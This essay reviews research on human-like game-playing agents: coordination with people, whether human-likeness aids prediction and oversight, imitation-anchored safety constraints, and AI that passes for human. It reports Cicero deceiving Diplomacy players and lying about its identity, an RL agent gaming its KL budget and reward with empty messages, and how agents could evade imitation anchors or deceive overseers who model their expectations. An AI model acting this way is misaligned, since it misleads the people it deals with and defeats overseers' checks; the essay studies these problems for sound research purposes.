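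In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to choose its actions based on its last five games with the same partner. Thirty-six people played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring, then rated the agents.

| Agent | Average score | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
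| Trained with a varied crowd | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Trained with hidden preferences | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT had the highest average in every column, but its lead in adaptivity was small and its score had the widest margin of error. The cloned agent scored almost as much as the agent trained with a varied group of partners, yet people rated it much lower for collaboration. The cloned agent had copied artificial agents, so this result isn't evidence against imitating people.

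People adapt too, and team scores may not show it. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a strategy. When people played with an AI partner, they gradually made more of the deliveries and left the onions to the agent, but the team's score stayed about the same. A score at the end of a study therefore reflects both the agent's ability to adapt and the person's.

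### Hints in Hanabi

Conventions matter more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. They must play cards of each colour in ascending order, and can share information only through a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned in training to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a human partner would have no way of knowing.

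Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play with two programs without telling them which was which. One followed rules written by a programmer. The other had learned by a version of self-play called Other-Play, which shuffles the names of the colours during training so that agents can't base a convention on an arbitrary colour. Scores with the two programs did not differ significantly in statistical terms, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner, which they trusted more and found easier to understand. Neither program had learned from human games, so the study doesn't show whether imitating people would make a learned partner more pleasant to play with.

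Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) did use human games, in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They first used piKL, the human-anchored search described earlier for Diplomacy, to improve an imitator into a human model that covered a range of skill. They then trained a partner for this model, penalizing it for departing from human play, and added anchored search during games. As a partner to a varied group of human players, the agent scored higher than expert humans did. Experts who played repeatedly with it also scored higher than they did with an agent trained only to respond well to a cloned human model.

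### Sharing a side in chess

A strong chess engine can be a bad teammate even when no convention is involved. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied two forms of team chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). In one, a coin toss before each turn decides whether the strong or the weak teammate moves. In the other, one teammate names a type of piece and the other chooses a move for a piece of that type. The weak teammates were versions of Maia.

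Suppose the strong engine can choose between two moves in the coin-toss game. A sharp move gives a 90% chance of winning if the team finds a difficult follow-up and 20% if it doesn't. A quiet move gives 70% whoever plays next. An ordinary engine picks the sharp move, because it would find the follow-up itself. But if the weak teammate finds it only 30% of the time, the sharp move is worth 41% when the teammate moves next. With a fair coin, its overall value is

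0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 41% = 65.5%,

so the quiet move is better.

Hamade and colleagues built engines that take the teammate into account, one of which uses Maia to predict the teammate's moves during search. Paired with a weak teammate, these engines beat teams led by an engine that was stronger in ordinary chess, because they steered the game towards positions their teammates could handle better. The teammates were programs, so the experiment is better evidence of how to use an accurate model of a weak player than of how much a person would benefit.

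### Resembling, modelling and adapting to people

The chess engines benefit from a model of human-like play, but they don't have to play like a person themselves. Carroll's imitator resembled people but hadn't learned how best to respond to them, and it was a worse partner for the proxy human than the agent trained with the same human model.

Playing like a person probably helps an agent most when its partner has to interpret its actions and people already share a convention for doing so. A hint in Hanabi is useful only if the other player understands it as intended. In Overcooked, a partner can see where the agent is going and what it is carrying, so playing like a person matters less.

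A model of people is useful when their choices differ predictably from the best ones, as a weak chess player's do, but it can mislead an agent that relies on it too much. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that computed the best response to their human model. It worked well with that exact model as its partner, but with the proxy human, a slightly different model of the same population, it often got stuck in loops and delivered little or nothing.

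Even with an accurate model of the average person, an agent can't predict which way its current partner will walk around the ring. It has to watch the partner to find out, and the studies of 2025 and 2026 suggest that people notice and value an agent that does this. Those studies cover short games in one or two kitchens, and neither used games with real people to compare its agent with one trained on human records. It is still unclear, then, how much human data would add to an agent that already adapts well.

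## Whether human-like agents are easier to predict and oversee

Team scores measure how well an agent works with a partner, but not whether a supervisor can tell when to leave it alone and when to step in. Intuitively, human-likeness should help with this. People predict what others will do by imagining what they would do themselves, so their predictions should tend to be right about an agent that acts like a human. The supervisor would then know when to rely on the agent and notice when it does something strange.

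The argument that human-like agents are easier to predict and oversee treats three abilities as one: predicting the agent's next action, predicting where it will fail, and recognising abnormal behaviour. Someone can have one of the first two without the other. A chess coach may be unable to guess a beginner's next move but know that the beginner will misplay most rook endings. A passenger may predict every turn a self-driving car makes on a familiar route but not know what it will do in snow.

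McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg hoped that their method would help in fields where people and algorithms share decisions, and Tang and colleagues presented Maia as a way to build systems that can guide people. But the experiments with Maia and Allie measured how well the engines match people's moves and strength, and what opponents thought of them. They didn't test whether people could supervise the engines better.

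### Whether people judge machines by themselves

The first step of the argument has some support in psychology. *Position* (2024), a paper on exaggerated claims about machine intelligence, quotes a 2007 article in which Epley and others held that people use what they know about themselves and humans in general to reason about unknown agents.

People may do this less when they know the agent is a machine. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave 203 online workers a trivia quiz with 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another player, either a person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of them then saw both real scores. The AI systems were language models chosen to match the human players' accuracy in each topic.

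Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to answer 3.0 more questions per set correctly than they had, and another person to answer 0.8 more. When they thought they had done badly, they also lowered their estimate for the other person but hardly changed their estimate for the AI.

Kelly and colleagues then compared several explanations of the estimates that participants made with feedback. For human players, the best explanation was that participants started from their own ability in each topic, adjusted it, and assumed that the other person found the same sets difficult. For AI players, the best explanation was that the estimates were unconnected to how participants saw themselves, but it gave the estimates a probability only about 5% higher, on average, than the explanation based on their own ability. For human players, the explanation based on their own ability led by about 14%.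 People seem to rely less on their view of themselves when judging a machine, but they may still use it to some extent.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people project human difficulty onto AI. They treat an AI's failure at a task people find easy, or its success at one people find hard, as strong evidence of its overall ability. This can mislead, since a pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but do little else. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes an earlier summary of the same research, which includes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, users lost more trust after those that were less similar, by human standards, to the answer they expected. The researchers conclude that making an AI seem human can backfire by encouraging people to project human difficulty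 onto it even more.

These findings favour an agent that has human strengths and weaknesses, since people would be right to expect them, and count against giving a human manner to a machine whose abilities are not human.

### Forecasting the next action

Some experiments on body movement vary human-likeness directly. The review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine* describes one in which people watched videos of a person or a humanoid robot handling an object that weighed between 100 and 400 grams but always looked the same. Viewers judged the weight as accurately from the robot's movements as from the person's when the robot's movements varied with the weight as a person's would. *Online prediction of others' actions* reports that people predict the movement of a figure made of points of light more easily when it moves like a human than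 when it moves in a simpler, non-human way. This result is more telling because the simpler movement should have been easier to predict if only simplicity mattered.

Observers may predict how a lifting arm will move by drawing on how they would move their own, but this wouldn't help them predict a chess move. Comparable experiments with game agents are hard to find.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this directly in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. They wrote ten scripts for a character in a small grid world, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner. Ten people then acted out their own interpretation of each script without seeing the code, so each behaviour had a programmed and a human version. In a second study, 25 people saw three example runs by a human player, watched the start of another, and predicted the player's next five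 actions. The researchers repeated this with the scripted characters.

On a benchmark made for the prediction algorithm ROTE, human players following a script were much harder for the algorithms to predict than computer-controlled characters following the same script. ROTE has a language model write many short programs that could explain the observed actions, then gives more weight to those that fit best. When predicting several steps ahead, it got 52% of the computer-controlled characters' actions right, but only 33% of the human players'. A language model asked to predict the actions directly got 34% and 18% right. There were six possible actions, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

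Jha and colleagues report that ROTE did about as well as the human predictors with both kinds of player. This suggests that people also found the scripts easier to predict, but with so few human predictors the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between them and ROTE. People did better than ROTE when a human player pursued a goal, such as moving pink blocks to a corner, and worse than ROTE with some repetitive patterns. An agent with a recognisable purpose may therefore be easier for people to predict, whether or not it resembles them.

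People don't always choose the same move in the same position, which limits how well a model can predict them. It also limits how well an observer can predict an imitator that samples moves in human proportions. If the imitator always plays the most popular move, as Maia does, an observer who knows that move can predict it every time. Maia may therefore be easier to predict than the people it copies, because it doesn't reproduce their variation. Stockfish's choices also vary little, but predicting them requires finding the best move, which most observers can't do.

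Designers can also aim for predictability without imitating anyone. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) describes robots that choose a plan so that an observer who has seen the first action or two can guess the rest. The researchers' model of how people guess was fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.87 between predicted and observed error rates. People who had seen none of the plan preferred a robot that took the most efficient route, while those who had seen one or two actions preferred a robot that planned to be predictable after one action. Some of the latter described the efficient robot as "very robotic" or "a dysfunctional computer", so an agent may seem like a machine partly because people can't predict it.

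### Forecasting failures

A more capable agent can be less safe to rely on if people misjudge which tasks it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) compare two programs in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* The first answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. The second also answers multivariable calculus questions, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second program does at least as well on every question, but someone who sees it solve multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics. If their questions divide evenly among the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong, whereas a user who gives the first program only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

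To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. Then they trained a network to predict when people change their minds, and used it to estimate what people would believe about eight language models after seeing one answer from each. They scored each belief as

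yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the estimated belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. At α = 1, which describes a user who relies on a model when it is more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 had the best rescaled score, 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. At α = 99, which describes a user who insists on 99% confidence, GPT-4 was worst with 0.379 and Alpaca best with 0.392.

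That reversal is small, and it depends on estimated beliefs about models from 2024 and earlier. The individual failures are more convincing. For example, Llama-2 correctly worked out which positions football players held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, which it got wrong. Their expectation would have been reasonable if a person had solved the first problem. But Vafa and colleagues compared models by size, not human-likeness, so their results don't show whether a model that imitates people more closely would fail in more predictable places.

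The trivia quiz comes closer to testing this. The language models matched the human players' accuracy in each topic, so their strengths and weaknesses were human-like in that respect. Participants still expected the AI to be about equally good at everything, and expected this much less of a person. After feedback on the first 15 of the 16 sets, their estimates for the AI still differed too little between topics, and they rated the more accurate AI players about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. Human-likeness therefore doesn't help an overseer much if the overseer doesn't know about it. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) also found that people have special expectations when they play against language models.

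Human-like play in familiar situations can also mislead overseers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a network that plays ordinary chess without search at a rating of 2750. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before the game, it drops close to amateur level. A person rated 2750 would not fall nearly that far, so an overseer who reasons from human players would expect the skill to carry over. This network learned from an engine's evaluations, but one that imitates people and has seen only ordinary games could have the same weakness, and observers could not detect it from the network's human-like play in those games.

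### Noticing abnormal behaviour

Experiments on whether people notice faults sooner in a human-like agent are also hard to find. In the chess Turing test described earlier, judges often misidentified their opponents and disagreed about what a missed checkmate meant. This is discouraging, because people who don't agree on what human play looks like can't easily spot departures from it.

The variety of human play also makes faults harder to detect. Suppose an overseer reviews every move that fewer than one player in 20 would make, and that 10% of a faithful imitator's moves are of this kind. If one move in 1,000 results from a fault, the overseer will review about 100 harmless moves for each fault. An agent that normally sticks to common moves would cause far fewer false alarms. A fault may also look like an ordinary human mistake. If an agent that copies beginners loses a rook, the overseer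 has no reason to suspect a fault, whereas the same loss by Stockfish would be alarming.

An agent can also match expectations on purpose. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe agents that model what people expect of them and either conform to those expectations or change them by explaining themselves. They point out that an agent could use the same model to deceive people. If an agent knows what would surprise its overseer, unsurprising behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe.

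An overseer may do better to learn what is normal for a particular agent. Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, observed a session of *Hey Robot*, a game in which players try to get a smart speaker to say a given word. Players first asked questions that made sense to them, then guessed that the speaker was picking up keywords and began to phrase their questions like web searches. Those who blamed themselves for failures seemed to learn more about the device than those who blamed it. Although this was only one session, it shows people forming expectations about a machine that doesn't think as they do.

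### Keeping a capable agent close to people

An overseer may notice a dangerous action too late to stop it, so some researchers try to make such actions unlikely. One proposal uses the KL penalty described earlier for chess and Diplomacy, with an imitator of trusted people as the anchor. If those people would never do something, the agent shouldn't either. The penalty suits this purpose because it is infinite for any action to which the imitator gives zero probability. Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty when they train a model on rewards, with the original text-predicting model as the anchor.

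*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection can fail in new situations, because the anchor is only a model of the trusted people. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator has limited data and gives pressing it a probability of 1%. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, since its loss on the person's actual choice is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. But an agent that presses the button 1% of the time incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the real person is infinite. An agent that always presses the button incurs a penalty of log 100, or about 4.6.

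A careful imitator has to assign some probability to many things people would never do, because it has too little data to rule them out. Cohen and colleagues analyse this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight.

Suppose one program describes the trusted people well, and a second adds an instruction to start maximising reward once some unprecedented event occurs. Both make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it can favour the first program. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the second program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. After the event, the agent can pursue its reward almost without restraint, and its total divergence from the imitator will be roughly Δ bits however long it continues.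 With Δ = 20, the imitator would assign the switch a probability of about one in a million, and the total divergence would be about 13.9 in the units used above.

More data helps very little. As the records grow, the simplest events that have never happened become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that their complexity increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

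Human-anchored chess search, which weights the imitator's probability for each move by the move's estimated value, has a similar weakness. In a position so unfamiliar that the imitator gives each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, these probabilities cancel out and the agent chooses by estimated value alone. An overseer's experience is also least useful in such positions.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the problem in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and served as the anchor. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the anchor to either 10 or 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

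The agent learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the scoring program counted each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent spent much of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral predicted more of them on its own. With a budget of 20, the agent also removed blank lines to fit in more empty replies. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's transcripts above the agent's in 85% of comparisons with a budget of 10, and 89% with a budget of 20.

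A divergence budget of 10 lets an agent adopt a behaviour that the imitator gives a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they're right, the agent was further from real people than its divergence from the imitator implied. The agent was silent at least as often in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low average divergence per token gives little reassurance.

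This experiment supports only part of the theory. The silence wasn't dangerous, and no real system can carry out Solomonoff induction. The theory also relies on strategies being simple because they earn nearly the highest possible reward, whereas silence would be simple under any reward. But the experiment does show an agent exploiting the probability that an imitator assigns to simple behaviour that is rare in people.

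### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor. It keeps every model of the trusted people that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it:

ν_α(a) = min ν(a), over all plausible models ν.

The setting α determines how much support a model needs to count as plausible. Suppose one plausible model gives actions A and B probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The cautious imitator gives A 60% and B 10%, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If any plausible model assigns zero probability to the trusted people taking an action, the imitator also gives that action zero probability, and the penalty rules it out.

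Cohen and colleagues sum up the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". When α is small enough, the plausible models very probably include the true model of the trusted people. If they do, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than those people would, so an agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator also stays within that divergence of the people.

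This protection requires the agent to sometimes stop and wait for a person, although the theory implies that it will need help less and less often. Nobody has tested the method in practice, because the exact calculation is intractable. Training several models and comparing them might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

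The constraint also limits capability, because ruling out radically inhuman behaviour can rule out brilliant inhuman solutions. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance, but not the best possible. Losing those solutions may be worth accepting where a strange action could do serious damage, but it would bring no benefit in a chess engine, since a strange move harms nobody.

### Teaching people the agent's ideas

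Developers could also keep an agent at full strength and teach people to understand it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero. They searched its internal activity for patterns that correspond to plans. They kept the patterns that helped another network learn AlphaZero's choices and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They then picked chess positions to illustrate each remaining pattern.

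Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, first tried to find the best move in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and part of its calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores also indicate how well the grandmasters could anticipate a superhuman player.

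| Grandmaster | Positions in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Each of them improved, but the fourth gained only one correct answer. The two tests used different positions, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Some of the gain could therefore come from easier positions or from learning to look for unusual moves in general.

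One successful concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king and makes a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Teaching another concept, which involved valuing space over material, seems not to have worked. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such position before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in another afterwards.

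Even after the lesson, these players missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. They sometimes mentioned the right move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect this happened because the players trusted more familiar strategies. An ordinary player would presumably find the ideas harder to learn.

People also learn from strong programs without such a course. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, by breaking away from traditional strategies, and notes that models can now explain their moves in English. A player who understands a strong program's ideas may be less likely to mistake a good but strange move for a fault. Schut and colleagues didn't test whether players notice when the program makes a bad move that resembles one of its good ideas.

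## When an agent passes for a person

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves knew it was a program. Other people have played against a program, or negotiated with one for two hours, and mistaken it for a person.

A program that goes unnoticed may be behaving like a person, letting others believe that it is one, misleading them within the game, or doing several of these at once. Maia plays like a person but under an engine's name. In an experiment described below, researchers told participants that their partner was a person when it was an algorithm that had not learned from human play. Misleading play can also occur on its own. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied Diplomacy agents that break plans they have agreed on with other agents. All the players are programs, so nobody can mistake one for a person. Park,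 Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, mention the poker program Pluribus, which bluffed people into folding, but poker players expect bluffs from any opponent, human or not.

A program's instructions can greatly affect whether it passes for a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's 1950 test, with interrogators talking to a person and a language model for five minutes. They told every model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and told some to also play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the person in 73% of games with this persona and 36% without it. For LLaMa-3.1, the figures were 56% and 38%. Bergen concluded that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human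 Than Real Humans*. The interrogators knew that one of the two was a program and had agreed to play a game in which they might be fooled.

### What disclosure costs

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In a common version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but over many rounds two players who keep cooperating score much higher than two who keep defecting.

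In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds with one partner, either another participant or a bot. The researchers told some participants truthfully which kind of partner they had and told others the opposite. The bot used the learning algorithm S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

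Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points. If this gap was the same for real bots and real people, the averages imply roughly these rates:

| Partner | Participants told it was a person | Participants told it was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 170 people, 46% cooperation | 180 people, 36% cooperation |
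| Bot | 160 people, 51% cooperation | 188 people, 41% cooperation |

The bot drew more cooperation than a person known to be human, but only when participants thought the bot was human. Cooperation between people declined during the game, while cooperation with bots stayed steady. A disclosed bot therefore eventually drew as much cooperation as people did, though no more than it had earlier.

Whether participants believed their partner was a bot had no significant effect on cooperation in the first round. From the second round, they cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot, whatever that partner had done so far. They seem to have started out about equally willing to cooperate, then responded less generously to the same behaviour when they thought it came from a bot. The gap did not shrink significantly with experience.

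Part of the gap may come from the bot's learning. S++ keeps an estimate of the payoff it can expect and tries less hard to reach mutual cooperation when that estimate falls. The estimate fell further in disclosed bots because their partners defected more. Participants who knew they were playing a bot may therefore have ended up with a worse partner than those who didn't.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that they were playing with a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as a human. These participants behaved much like those who had received no advice. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

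The experimenters told every participant either the truth or a lie about their partner. If they had said nothing, a bot might have done better than one disclosed as a bot and worse than one described as human. Researchers can also conceal a program without stating anything false. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people took turns with GPT-5 at describing and identifying abstract figures. The researchers called GPT-5 only a "partner" in the instructions, but they first made participants wait for a random time, as if the software were finding them another person.

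#### Later experiments with language models

In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied only what kind of opponent people were led to believe they faced. Thirty people each played 50 rounds against a supposed rule-based program, 50 against a language model and 50 against a supposed person. GPT-4 Turbo chose the opponent's moves in all three conditions. For the supposed person, an experimenter sat in a neighbouring glass room and pretended to play.

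Participants cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed person and about 48% with either kind of program. The gap was smaller than in 2019, and it differed between men and women. Men cooperated 58% of the time with the supposed person and 42% with the supposed rule-based program. Women cooperated 53% of the time with the supposed rule-based program and, the overall averages imply, only about 50% with the supposed person. With 15 men and 15 women, the difference between the sexes may not be real, but it is a reason not to assume that disclosure always reduces cooperation by the same amount.

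People may cooperate with an agent they know is a machine as much as they would with a person if they can chat with it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them knowingly against GPT-5.2. After each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so games lasted five rounds on average. People cooperated with the model 49% of the time without communication and 84% of the time if they could chat with it once before the game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. Pairs of people who chatted before every round cooperated about 8 points less than people did with the model.

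This is good evidence that people will cooperate with a known machine, but it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. It was therefore probably a more reliable partner than another participant would have been. People may have been biased against a machine partner and still cooperated more because it cooperated so reliably. Anwar and Georgalos also had no pairs of people playing without chat, so they can't tell whether chat removed a bias against machines or there was no bias to begin with.

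They cite several experiments from 2025 in which cooperation did fall when people knew they faced an AI. They also describe a 2021 study in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. If people usually cooperate less with AI because they are more willing to exploit it, telling them that a bot is a good partner won't help much, which would explain why the advice failed in 2019.

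### Cicero

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, Meta's agent for Diplomacy with private messages. Meta took a language model trained on internet text and trained it further to imitate 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games. Cicero's planner works like Diplodocus's, except that the imitator it uses as an anchor also takes the messages as input. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, the imitator gives that withdrawal a higher probability, and the planner takes this into account.

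After predicting the other players' orders, Cicero chooses the action a with the largest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected score, τ(a) is the probability that the imitator gives to the action, and λ is 0.003. Suppose the imitator thinks a person would keep a certain promise 95% of the time and break it 5% of the time. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × log 19, or about 0.009. If scores run from 0 to 1, Cicero will break the promise for a gain of one percentage point. It uses a larger λ to predict other players, so the conversation affects what Cicero expects of them more than it affects Cicero's own orders.

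The planner also controls the messages. Each message starts from an "intent", a set of orders for Cicero and for the recipient. Cicero's own orders for the current turn are the ones it plans to carry out. Recorded messages don't come with intents, so the researchers used a second model to infer them. They trained that model only on situations where a lie detector judged the player truthful. Filters screened the messages Cicero generated, removing most nonsense, many messages that contradicted the plan, and messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by revealing an attack.

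Cicero is honest in a narrow sense, because a message should match its plan at the time of writing. But Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message, and it played the latest plan. Its intended orders for later turns came from a model that imitates people, not from the planner, so a promise about next year was a guess at what a person might intend.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

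#### What the opponents knew

The website told users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents, but it did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing one. In the paper's supplement, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) say they withheld this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and because they expected players who knew about it to favour it or turn against it. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players had said that they tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Afterwards, the researchers told all the players about Cicero and asked for consent to publish their conversations.

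Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero passed as a human player in all 40 games. No message during a game suggested that anyone thought it was an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. This is weaker evidence than passing a Turing test, because nobody had asked the players to judge whether their opponents were human. The players had little reason to wonder about this, and they had only five minutes per turn to negotiate with up to six others.

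Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which players knew that a bot was present and guessed who was human. The researchers scored the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of suspected players that were Cicero with the share of Ciceros that players suspected. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and they conclude that people who know about such agents can reliably identify Cicero.

 

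However, Cicero controlled about two-thirds of each person's opponents. If the score measures how well players picked out Cicero, someone who labelled every opponent a bot would also have scored about 0.8. The score may have risen during the game partly because players accused more of their opponents of being bots as time went on.

#### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with, and one of the researchers said it would never intentionally backstab. Park and colleagues searched the game records for counterexamples. In one game Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It promised England protection if anyone entered the North Sea, then told Germany they were ready to attack. In the same game it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England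 instead.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so they don't need to show that Cicero has intentions. Their examples refute the claim that it never backstabs, but selected examples can't settle whether it is "largely honest", which depends on how often it misleads people. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted cases by comparing messages with the orders that followed and by asking players to mark messages they thought were lies.

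| Messages sent to people | From people | From Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient thought it was a lie | 7.1% | 14.4% |
| Sender broke a commitment | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 21.1% | 10.9% |

By this count, Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people did, but people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. The count is rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real broken commitments. It also misses betrayals of general alliances, which are some of the most important betrayals. But suspicion was even less reliable, since people caught only five of the 45 lies other people told them.

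Deception may also have contributed less to Cicero's victories than the transcripts suggest. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero and let some copies send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. People may respond to messages differently than copies of Cicero do, but Cicero's tactics alone were very strong.

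In another of Park and colleagues' examples, Cicero broke down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Diplomacy players expect lies about alliances and attacks, but this message gave a false impression of who was playing. Cicero's honesty training tied its messages to its planned orders, which a remark about a girlfriend doesn't contradict. The language model had learned from messages written by people, who can say such things truthfully.

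### AlphaStar on the public ladder

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game *StarCraft II* from recorded human games and self-play. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, announced on 10 July 2019 that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, where players compete for a rating.

Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* told players that they could opt in through a window in the game and change their minds at any time. Those who opted in might meet AlphaStar in a small number of matches, but would not learn which ones. Blizzard explained that DeepMind wanted to test the agent against people using their usual mix of strategies. Results counted towards players' ratings as normal.

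DeepMind also capped how fast AlphaStar could act and let it see only what was in the camera's view. Scientific American reports that critics had called its earlier wins over professionals unfair because of its superhuman speed and precision. The limits presumably also made it harder to recognise as an agent.

AlphaStar also misled opponents within the game. Park and colleagues describe how it sent troops towards one place as a distraction while preparing to attack elsewhere. Human players feint too, and opponents who had opted in had little reason to object. Hiding that a player is an AI needs a separate justification from feinting, but in this case there was a justification for each.

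### Copies of one person

An agent can also pass for a particular person. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as one trained on an individual's data to simulate what that individual would do in new situations. The personal versions of Maia described earlier are examples. A mimetic model involves four roles: the target, whom it copies; the creator, who builds it; the operator, who uses it; and the interactor, who deals with it. One person can fill several roles. If a chess player downloads a model of her next opponent and practises against it, she is both operator and interactor, and her opponent is the target.

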